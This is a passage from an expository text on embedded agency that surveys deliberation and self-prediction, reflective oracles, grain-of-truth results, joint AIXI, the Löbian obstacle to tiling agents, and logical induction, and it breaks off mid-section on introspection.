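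Hájek thinks that assigning probabilities to one's own choices while deliberating is both natural and hard to avoid. People are uncertain what they will do while they deliberate, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. Someone choosing wine at dinner can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and that both are likelier than a shot of petrol. If she has a probability for her choice in the morning, loses it when she starts to deliberate, and regains it when she decides, these changes break the usual Bayesian rules for changing one's mind, because no evidence prompts them.

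Hájek's most damaging objection is that the thesis rules out probabilities for more than the agent's own choices. Suppose a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he gives to her worrying is also a probability that he will go to Iraq, so Levi's strong thesis forbids it. Hájek acknowledges that a defender can accept this consequence, but the defender would then have to rule out probabilities for many ordinary events outside the chooser's head. In the rest of *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek rebuts the main arguments for the thesis, including the one from betting, and suggests theoretical uses for the disputed probabilities.

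James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, also allows a deliberating agent to have beliefs about what she will do. But he holds that an agent who regards herself as free need not match these beliefs to her prior evidence, a claim he calls the Evidential Autonomy Thesis. A woman who has taken the five every time before can be confident that she will take the ten today, because she is deciding to take it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) also finds no fallacy in letting prior beliefs about one's own action influence the decision, even if the person then either predicts wrongly or acts against his own preferences. It compares this conflict with the halting problem, where the usual response is to deny that the perfect predictor exists.

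Yang Liu and Huw Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that much of this disagreement is about words. Deliberation does crowd out prediction if a degree of belief is by definition something that shows up in betting behaviour, as Frank Ramsey proposed, but not if the definition is slightly broader. They consider Joyce's thesis effectively the same as Levi's. Their own explanation is that a person's present-tense view of her own mind is "transparent". When asked whether she believes it will rain, she thinks about the weather and not about herself. Similarly, when asked which bill she will take, she thinks about which bill to take, so her answer is a decision even if she phrases it as a forecast. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova states the disputed thesis as the claim that it is irrational, while deliberating, to take into account evidence about what one is likely to do.

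On that reading, the thesis fits the five-and-ten problem well. The spurious proof is evidence about what the agent will do, but the agent mistakenly lets it determine what the ten is worth. The chicken rule can be seen as a crude way to enforce Levi's weak thesis, since it stops the agent from ruling out any option before it has chosen. But while a person can leave open the question of what she will do just by continuing to deliberate, a program with its own source code and enough time to search for proofs will answer that question about itself unless its designer prevents it.

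Levi's stronger thesis, that the agent should have no probabilities for its options at all, is harder to apply to an embedded agent. Hájek imagines a man who believes that his twin, who faces the same decision, will choose as he does. Under the strong thesis, the man may not assign a probability to his twin's choice either. A program that runs on many machines would be unable to assign probabilities to what its copies will do, what a predictor that simulates it will predict, or what anyone whose plans depend on the copies will do.

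## Can randomising remove the paradoxes of agents that predict each other?

Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors, and each can read the other's source code and correctly predict its move. If the first is going to play rock, the second predicts this and plays paper. But the first predicts paper, so it plays scissors, not rock. The same reasoning rules out paper and scissors. No pair of moves is consistent with both programs predicting correctly and playing to win.

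*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) analyses the same problem in Matching Pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. A player can't predict its opponent by running the opponent's program, because that program would run the player's own program in turn and neither would finish. A halting oracle doesn't help either, because it only answers questions about ordinary programs, and a player that uses the oracle isn't one.

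Game theorists avoid the contradiction with mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each move. If both programs play rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each, every move wins, loses and draws equally often, so neither program can gain by changing only its own strategy. Strategies with this property form a Nash equilibrium. Each program can predict the other's strategy exactly and still have no reason to change its own. Randomising removes the contradiction because a correct prediction only has to give the probabilities of the other program's moves. Any guess about the actual move will still be wrong two times in three.

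Fallenstein and colleagues object that game theory still treats players as special. A theorist has to list the players and their options, although in the real world players are physical objects, like rocks or clouds. The researchers want an agent that treats its opponents as an ordinary part of its environment, so its hypotheses about the environment must include agents as powerful as itself.

### Realizability and the grain of truth

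The usual guarantees that a Bayesian agent will learn to predict well assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A robot in a warehouse is unlikely to have an exact description of the warehouse among its hypotheses, but it could have one without contradiction.

In games, the corresponding assumption is that each player gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this a grain of truth in 1993. They proved that if the assumption holds in an infinitely repeated game and each player plays optimally given its beliefs, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. This assumption is hard to satisfy because each player's optimal strategy depends on its hypotheses about the others, whose strategies depend on their own hypotheses.

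Assuming that each agent gives positive probability to the other's true strategy can lead to a contradiction. Suppose that two players repeat Matching Pennies forever, that each cares only about the current round, and that each considers only strategies that never randomise. Under the assumption, both eventually predict the other's next move correctly and with near certainty. Both would then win every round, which is impossible because each round has only one winner. So at least one player must give zero probability to the other's true strategy.

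Adding the missing strategy may not help, because each addition can make another necessary, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes. If we add one player's optimal strategy to the other's hypotheses, the other player's beliefs change, and its optimal strategy may change too. The new strategy may be missing from the first player's hypotheses, and so on. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that already contains the optimal responses to beliefs about that set.

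Small solutions are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always scores higher, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The set contains strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for ever. It also contains the version with no fixed round. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies its opponent is using, one of them is optimal. But if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the optimal response is no longer in the set. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and AIXI is an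 extreme example.

### What a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle. According to Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Taylor and Fallenstein developed the idea from earlier work by Christiano.

A query is a pair $(M, p)$. $M$ is a program that can flip coins and consult the oracle, and that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. The number $p$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The query asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and the oracle follows three rules:

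- If $P(M = 1) > p$, it answers 1.
- If $P(M = 1) < p$, it answers 0.
- If $P(M = 1) = p$, it may answer either way, with any probabilities.

Let $M$ be a program that obtains its own source code, queries the oracle on whether $M$ will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $x$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - x$.

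If $1 - x > 1/2$, the oracle must answer 1, so $x = 1$ and $1 - x = 0$, a contradiction. If $1 - x < 1/2$, the oracle must answer 0, so $x = 0$ and $1 - x = 1$, also a contradiction. That leaves $x = 1/2$. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle may answer at random, and a fair coin gives the right probabilities. If the program asked about 0.8 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning would give $1 - x = 0.8$, so the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.2.

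Suppose a program outputs the oracle's answer unchanged, and let $x$ be the probability that it outputs 1. The rules allow $x$ to be 0, 1/2 or 1, so there are several reflective oracles, which differ in their answers about this program.

Probabilities alone would not be enough to avoid the liar paradox. If an oracle reported the exact probability $P(M = 1)$ that a program $M$ outputs 1, then $M$ could look up its own probability and, with certainty, output 1 if it was at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Any probability the oracle reported would be wrong. With a reflective oracle, a program can narrow down its probability by asking about one threshold after another, but if a threshold equals the probability exactly, the oracle may answer at random. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, this uncertainty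 about the exact value blocks the diagonal argument.

### Why such an oracle exists

For a single program, we can solve for $x$ by hand. But programs can query the oracle about other programs that query it about them, so Fallenstein and colleagues have to find consistent answers to all queries at once. They consider complete assignments, which give, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1 and, for each program, the probability that it outputs 1.

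Every assignment implies requirements for the next one. The oracle's answer to $(M, p)$ must be 1 if the assignment puts $M$'s probability above $p$, and 0 if it puts it below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. A program's probability must equal the probability assigned to its state one step later, averaged over the possible results if that step is a coin flip or a call to the oracle. An assignment that meets its own requirements is a fixed point, and it describes a reflective oracle.

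Brouwer's theorem, which shows that some published forecasts can come true, needs a continuous function, but here the required answer jumps from 0 to 1 when $M$'s probability passes $p$. Kakutani's theorem covers functions that take each point to a set of points. It requires the space of assignments to be compact and convex, which it is because every entry lies between 0 and 1. Each of the sets must be non-empty, closed and convex, and the limit of any sequence of permitted pairs must also be permitted. These conditions hold because the oracle may give any probability at the jump, so a vertical line joins 0 to 1 there on a graph. Since there are infinitely many queries, the proof uses Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

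Negation has no fixed point on the two truth values, but the corresponding map on probabilities, $x \mapsto 1 - x$, has one at $1/2$.

### From oracle to equilibrium

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let $u(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$P(E = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(u(1) - u(0) + 1\big).$$

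This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle about $(E, 1/2)$ and takes whichever action the oracle returns. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may choose at random. An agent with more than two actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, can compare them two at a time.

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher play heads. The matcher's expected utility is $q$ for heads and $1 - q$ for tails, so its program $E$ outputs 1 with probability $q$. The mismatcher's $E$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - p$. If $q$ were above 1/2, the matcher would always play heads, so the mismatcher would always play tails and $q$ would be 0. If $q$ were below 1/2, the matcher would always play tails, so the mismatcher would always play heads and $q$ would be 1. So $q = 1/2$, and similar reasoning gives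 $p = 1/2$.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries, and that for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle produces it. The players' randomness comes entirely from the oracle.

The construction does not solve the five-and-ten problem. To calculate $u(a)$, the agent needs a program that returns what would happen if its action were $a$, and Fallenstein and colleagues assume that it has one. The agent is inside the environment, but the theorist has already specified where its action enters. The construction also uses causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, so an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy will defect.

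### Learning to predict equals

A Nash equilibrium of this kind assumes that the players already know each other's strategies. Leike and colleagues extend the method to agents that have to learn. They assume each agent has finitely many actions and percepts, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and agents discount future rewards at a computable rate. They consider the class of all environments that a program with a given reflective oracle can simulate. This class includes every computable environment, including those with other agents that follow computable strategies. An agent with a suitable prior over the class can compute its own optimal strategy with the same oracle, so the class also includes environments containing other such agents.

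They also show that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, by describing a program whose guesses converge on its answers. At stage $k$, the program considers only the first $k$ queries on a list, rounds all probabilities to multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs each machine for at most $k$ steps. This leaves finitely many possible sets of answers, so the program can check each for consistency. It extends a consistent set to the next stage and goes back if no extension works. It can go back to any stage only finitely often, so its answers converge.

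A grain of truth, meaning that each agent gives the truth some positive probability, doesn't ensure good play when the agents have to learn the game as well as each other's strategies. Suppose the matcher always repeats heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds and could win them all. But each player is almost certain that any departure from its routine will earn it nothing ever again, so neither departs and discovers its mistake.

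Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. An agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again, which makes it explore. If all agents do this in an unknown computable environment, then for any margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that an agent's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to the others approaches 1. The agents still typically don't learn what would happen in situations that never arise.

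Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They give one for games in which the players know the payoffs and see each other's moves. Players with suitable priors who play optimally given their own beliefs end up close to a Nash equilibrium, without added exploration and without needing to know that the others are Bayesian. If players of Matching Pennies care little about the future, both end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability.

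Earlier theorists had proved such results impossible under various conditions. John Nachbar's theorems require, roughly, that for every randomised strategy in the set there is also a deterministic one that makes only moves the randomised strategy might well have made. The oracle's set does not meet this condition. It contains a strategy that goes through a list of all programs, one per round, and does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for that round's program. Every deterministic strategy in the set therefore makes at least one move that this strategy would never make.

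Dean Foster and Peyton Young's impossibility result is harder to dismiss. They add a small random number to each payoff, so that two moves are almost never exactly equal in value. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, and in a game like Matching Pennies they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of strategies is countable, which excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They also argue that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal in value. This answers the objection mathematically, but the players then randomise because the oracle has adjusted their beliefs to produce a tie, and nothing in their own situation explains why those beliefs should be so finely balanced.

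### Joint AIXI

We can also make AIXI predict its own actions without giving its hypotheses an oracle. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input, but joint AIXI's produce the whole history, actions included. If $h$ is the history so far and $a$ is the action that joint AIXI is considering, the weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$ becomes

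$$w_i(h, a) = \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(h, a)}{\sum_j w_j\, \nu_j(h, a)},$$

where $w_i$ is its prior weight and $\nu_i(h, a)$ is the probability it gives to that history followed by that action.

The agent therefore treats its own action as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable so far, and one gives the agent a 90% chance of going left while the other gives it a 10% chance. When joint AIXI evaluates going left, it raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 90%, whereas ordinary AIXI would leave it at 50%. Wyeth and Hutter classify this as a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for.

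Joint AIXI predicts its own actions, but none of its hypotheses about them is correct, because it chooses actions by a calculation that none of the hypotheses can carry out. Since realizability fails in this way, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which the actions can be any sequence.

The negative result concerns a simple environment in which each action is 0 or 1 and the percept is a copy of it. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never fully learns this rule. It infinitely often gives the correct percept a probability below some fixed number less than 1, so the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks to zero. In ordinary AIXI, the copying rule is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the run never falls below that hypothesis's prior weight.

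The positive result requires a small change, normalising, which means rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1. They can add up to less because Solomonoff's prior includes programs that stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with normalisation, the probability of the correct next percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment among the hypotheses, whatever the agent does. Therefore, even the unnormalised predictor doesn't come to expect the wrong percept in the copying environment. It might give the right one a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one almost nothing, with nearly 0.4 left for no percept at all.

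Both results are about prediction, and neither shows how well joint AIXI would act. The troublesome sequence of actions can't be computable, and joint AIXI might never choose it. It is also unknown whether the normalised version learns environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter think including machines with a reflective oracle among AIXI's hypotheses neatly resolves these problems, because AIXI's own actions then fall within its hypotheses.

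### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two approaches. Its agents predict their own actions together with their percepts, and each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that covers the agent's policy as well as its environment. Their predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. The paper proves that this predictor exists and presents it as an alternative to reflective oracles. With it, the agents are guaranteed to have a grain of truth even though their hypotheses include all computable universes, whereas Joint AIXI has no such guarantee.

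An earlier agent called Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but according to Wyeth and Hutter it initially treats its policy and environment as independent, unlike the embedded agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two dissimilar agents, because a program can reuse most of one agent's code for the other. The prior favours short descriptions, so before an agent has met any others, it expects them to resemble it somewhat.

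This changes how an agent plays against its copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player $3 and mutual defection pays each $1. If only one player defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. An agent assigns probability 0.9 to its opponent making the same choice. Given that it cooperates, it expects 0.9 × 3 = $2.70. Given that it defects, it expects 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = $1.40. It therefore cooperates, although mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

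*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines two new equilibria for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are optimal given how similar the agents really are. Agents with a grain of truth are certain to approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they approach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. The distinction matters because an agent that always defects gets no evidence about how its opponent would respond to cooperation, so its beliefs about cooperating can be wrong even if it predicts everything that does happen very well. Similarly, the agent that always takes the five-dollar bill gets no evidence about what would happen if it chose differently.

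### The choice of oracle

Reflective oracles show that an agent can reason consistently about its world without being more powerful than everything in it. But they don't remove the God's-eye view. Each hypothesis used by the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues is still an outside view, a program that simulates an entire environment and returns a description of what happened. The theorist also still views the system from outside, and has to pick one reflective oracle out of many.

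The choice of oracle can decide what the agents do. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and each has to keep left or right. There are three Nash equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each chooses at random with equal probabilities. For each equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that produces it. Nothing about the cars, the road or the drivers' preferences determines which oracle the drivers have. If they had different oracles, so that one driver expected everybody to keep left and the other expected everybody to keep right, they would crash, because each oracle would be right only about drivers who used it.

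Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They describe the assumption that all players use the same oracle as critical but hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption seems more reasonable for one agent that predicts only itself and its environment, since that agent can use a single oracle for both.

The choice of oracle can also bring in information from outside. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the definition to programs that may never halt. Such a program may have no output for the oracle to get right, so the oracle can answer questions about it in any consistent way, and those answers can encode anything. Wyeth and colleagues show that any probability distribution over histories, even an uncomputable one, is therefore computable with some reflective oracle. To that extent, the outside view remains in the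 choice of oracle. Game theorists already faced a version of this difficulty in explaining how players come to expect the same equilibrium.

All these constructions also assume unlimited computation. No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, so no agent in a computable world can consult one. An agent smaller than its world has to act on beliefs it hasn't finished working out. It can run the limit-computable version and stop early, but it can't tell whether its answers so far are close to the final ones. Wyeth and Hutter consider unlimited computation the main serious limitation of the oracle-based AIXI, and they don't know how such an agent would reason about improving itself.

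## Can an agent hold consistent beliefs about its own beliefs?

Standard probability theory cannot describe an agent that is still working out what its beliefs imply. It assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows all the implications. Under one of the theory's laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply this law in *Logical Induction* to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In standard logic, any statement implies a mathematical truth, so if the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

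The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can offer a Dutch book to any agent whose probabilities break them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. The bookmaker doesn't need to know more than the agent about coin tosses or horses, but he does need to know the logic. Suppose an agent that hasn't calculated a particular digit of pi will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit knows whether to buy or sell, so he can't lose, and only a logically omniscient agent is safe from every such bet.

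### No program has fully coherent beliefs

Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory, so a program cannot reach this ideal however much time it has. We can prove this with a sentence about the program's own output.

Let $T$ be a consistent theory that includes arithmetic. Suppose that a program $P$ takes any sentence and returns a probability, giving 1 to everything $T$ proves and 0 to everything $T$ refutes. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence $G$ for which

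$$T \text{ proves } G \leftrightarrow P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Since the program $P$ always gives an answer, $T$ can prove what $P$ returns by going through the calculation step by step. If $P$ gives $G$ a probability below 1/2, $T$ proves this, so $T$ proves $G$, and $P$ should have returned 1. If $P$ gives $G$ a probability of 1/2 or more, $T$ proves that too, so $T$ refutes $G$, and $P$ should have returned 0.

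An agent's probabilities must therefore be either uncomputable or, at least for a time, incoherent. An incoherent agent can try to correct its beliefs as it proves more theorems. The obvious method is to start from a computable prior and update on each theorem, but Demski and Garrabrant report that the agent's beliefs can then oscillate wildly and never settle, because the prior contains no correct hypothesis.

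### The Löbian obstacle

An agent could instead ignore probabilities and act only on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve building other agents much like themselves, which may build others in turn. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, such an agent trusts its successors if it can prove that their conclusions will be true. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping those goals oneself, so the problem of trust also arises for an agent that builds nothing.

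Suppose that a controller runs a chemical plant and takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action keeps the pressure safe. It can hand the plant over to a faster controller that follows the same rule with the same $T$. For each action $b$, let $S_b$ be the sentence "if the successor does $b$, the pressure stays safe". Before it approves the handover, the controller tries to prove $S_b$ in $T$ as follows:

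1. Suppose the successor does $b$. By its design, $T$ proves $S_b$, so $\Box S_b$.
2. If $\Box S_b$, then $S_b$.
3. So $S_b$ is true, and since the successor does $b$, the pressure stays safe.

Löb's theorem restricts line 2. $T$ proves "if $\Box S_b$, then $S_b$" only if it already proves $S_b$. The controller can therefore use line 2 only for actions that $T$ can prove safe without it. To approve the handover, the controller would need such a proof for every action the successor might take, which defeats the purpose of building a faster controller. For the same reason, it cannot adopt line 2 as a principle for all sentences.

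An engineer who believes that $T$ proves only truths has no such difficulty. She accepts line 2 for every action at once and approves the successor without knowing what it will do. She reasons in a stronger system, which adds to $T$ every sentence of the form "if $T$ proves $X$, then $X$". If the original system is $T_0$ and hers is $T_1$, strengthening $T_1$ in the same way gives $T_2$, and so on. A controller that uses $T_{10}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_9$, which can approve one that uses $T_8$. After ten generations, the plant has a controller that uses $T_0$ and can't approve a successor by this method.

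People seem to trust their future selves without such proofs. Someone driving to a new city plans the route but not every step, and trusts herself to manage the rest. In what Demski and Garrabrant call Vingean reflection, an agent similarly trusts its future self to apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, without predicting exactly what it will do. But an agent that trusts its future self for no reason can fail in the opposite way, by putting off a task forever because it can always do it later. Demski and Garrabrant report that the positive results so far apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one.

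*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is only nearly certain of its future conclusions might therefore avoid the obstacle posed by the theorem.

### The probabilistic reflection principle

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a way for an agent to have coherent probabilities about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

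They add a symbol $P$ to the language of a theory, so that its sentences can mention the agent's probabilities. We might want the agent to know these probabilities exactly:

$$a \le P(\varphi) \le b \;\Rightarrow\; P(a \le P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) \le b) = 1.$$

In words, if the probability of $\varphi$ lies between $a$ and $b$, inclusive, the agent is certain that it does. This demand is too strong. Let $G$ again be equivalent to "the probability of $G$ is below 1/2". If its probability were 0.4, the agent would be certain of that and therefore of $G$, so the probability would be 1. If its probability were 0.5 or 0.6, the agent would be certain that $G$ is false, so the probability would be 0.

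The probabilistic reflection principle weakens the demand by excluding the endpoints:

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b) = 1.$$

This still rules out 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of $G$. But if the probability is exactly 1/2, the principle only makes the agent certain that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on, never that it is exactly 1/2. The agent can therefore give probability 1/2 to the claim that the probability of $G$ is below 1/2, matching the probability it gives $G$, as required. From outside, we can see that the claim is false.

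Tarski's theorem rules out a truth predicate that is exactly right about every sentence. The agent's knowledge of its own probabilities is instead accurate to within any positive margin, however small, and the remaining error is enough to avoid the contradiction. If the agent gives any positive probability to the claim that $P(\varphi)$ lies between $a$ and $b$, inclusive, then the claim is true. If $P(\varphi)$ were above $b$, for example, the principle would make the agent certain of that, and the claim would have probability 0.

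The proof that such probabilities exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as the proof for reflective oracles later did. It assigns each candidate $P$ the set of all coherent distributions $Q$ that are certain of the theory and of every true statement of the form "$a < P(\varphi) < b$". This set is nonempty because we can take any interpretation of the theory and let the new symbol stand for $P$. It also contains every mixture of any two of its members. The theorem then gives a $P$ that belongs to its own set, as the principle requires.

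Kakutani's theorem also requires the limit of permitted pairs to be permitted, which is why the endpoints matter. Suppose a sequence of candidates gives $\varphi$ the probabilities 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on, approaching 0.5. If 0.5 lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, the candidates' probabilities eventually do too, so their $Q$s are then certain of the statement, and so is the limiting $Q$. But no candidate gives exactly 0.5, so none of their $Q$s has to be certain of that value, and the limiting $Q$ may not be either.

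However, no program can compute these probabilities, by the argument about $P$ and $G$ above, because they are coherent and assign probability 1 to the theory's axioms. The proof shows that they exist but gives no way to find them.

The agent also cannot believe that the principle applies to it. Suppose the agent is certain that its own probabilities are coherent, and let $G$ be the sentence "the probability of $G$ is below 0.99". By the same reasoning as before, the probability of $G$ is exactly 0.99, so the agent assigns probability 0.99 to the claim that $G$'s probability is below 0.99. If that claim were true and the principle held, the agent would be certain of the claim, and hence of $G$, so $G$'s probability would be 1, contradicting the claim. The agent must therefore assign probability at least 0.99 to the principle being false. The same argument works for 0.999 and every other number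 below 1, so the agent is certain that the fully general principle is false of its own probabilities, and only someone outside the agent can correctly say that it is true.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues accept that a program's probabilities are incoherent on any given day and ask how the program should improve them. They describe its beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day $n$ means the program gives the sentence probability 0.75 that day. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. By day $n$, for example, it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

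Traders buy and sell shares at the market's prices. A trader is a rule that produces a trading strategy each day, and the strategy sets how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. Two restrictions apply:

- The trader must be efficient, so the time it takes to write its strategy for day $n$ may grow only as a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.
- The strategy must be continuous, so a very small change in prices can cause only a very small change in the number of shares traded.

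Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds to value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world marks every sentence true or false, and it need not be consistent with the whole theory. Each day, they consider the worlds that the rules for "and", "or" and "not" allow, given the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth in these worlds, over all days, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

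For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, the deductive process publishes a proof on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which is the most it could lose. From day 10 every share is worth $1 in all remaining worlds, so the trader gains another 50 cents a day without limit.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will prove or refute. Suppose "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is provable but neither part is, and a trader buys ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents. The shares cost $5, but once the process publishes "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", they are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

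A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it. The criterion is weaker than the old ban on Dutch books, since it only protects against bookmakers whose strategies a fast program can produce. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such a market for any deductive process. Since traders react continuously to prices, a fixed-point argument gives prices at which a trader has no reason to trade. The program combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader can gain almost nothing.

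Many good habits of reasoning follow from the criterion, because some trader could keep profiting from a market that lacked them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. A logical inductor eventually assigns high probability, by day $n$, to "on input $n$, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", even if running the program would take thousands of years. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the inductor assigns about 10% probability to the claim that such a digit is a 7.

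A logical inductor's prices are fully coherent in the limit, but before then they can violate the rules of probability. On day 17, it might give "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" a probability of 0.12 and $\psi$ a probability of 0.01. The usual formula would then make the probability of $\varphi$ given $\psi$ 1,200%.

### A sentence about its own price

Let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below 50 cents", which exists by the diagonal lemma. If the price on day $n$ is 40 cents, $\chi_n$ is true and a buyer makes 60 cents a share. If the price is 60 cents, $\chi_n$ is false and a seller makes 60 cents a share.

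Suppose the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is 45 cents or less for infinitely many $n$. A trader can buy one share at such a price, wait until the deductive process confirms that the sentence is true, and then repeat this with a later sentence. It gains at least 55 cents each time and never has more than 45 cents at risk, so it exploits the market. To keep its strategy continuous, it reduces its purchases gradually to zero between 45 and 46 cents. A seller can exploit the market in the same way if the price is 55 cents or more on infinitely many days. In a logical inductor, this price must therefore eventually stay between 45 and 55 cents. The same argument applies to any narrower band around 50 cents, so the price converges to 50 cents.

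A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would still make about 50 cents a day, and no market could prevent it. The continuity restriction excludes this trader. A continuous strategy that buys at 49.9 cents and sells at 50.1 must shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, so at some price in between it does nothing. In effect, traders can respond to prices only with finite precision.

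Each price is nevertheless a definite number, so each $\chi_n$ is either true or false. If $\chi_n$ were true on 60% of days in the long run, a trader could buy it every day at about 50 cents and gain an average of 10 cents a share. The fraction of true sentences therefore keeps returning arbitrarily close to one half, and no efficient trader can predict which side of 50 cents the price will fall on. If the threshold in the sentence is 80 cents instead, the price converges to 80 cents. Once day $n$ has passed, anyone with enough computing power can compute that day's price, and later prices of $\chi_n$ approach $1 or zero.

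The reflective oracle answers a similar question about itself by randomizing. The market doesn't have to randomize, because its traders find the last digits of its prices unpredictable enough to serve the same purpose.

### Introspection and self-trust

The introspection theorem states what a logical inductor knows about its current probabilities. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ be sentences that a fast program can write down one after another, and let $P_n$ be the prices on day $n$. Simplifying slightly, for any bounds $a$ and $b$ there are margins $\delta_n$ and $\varepsilon_n$ that shrink to zero, such that

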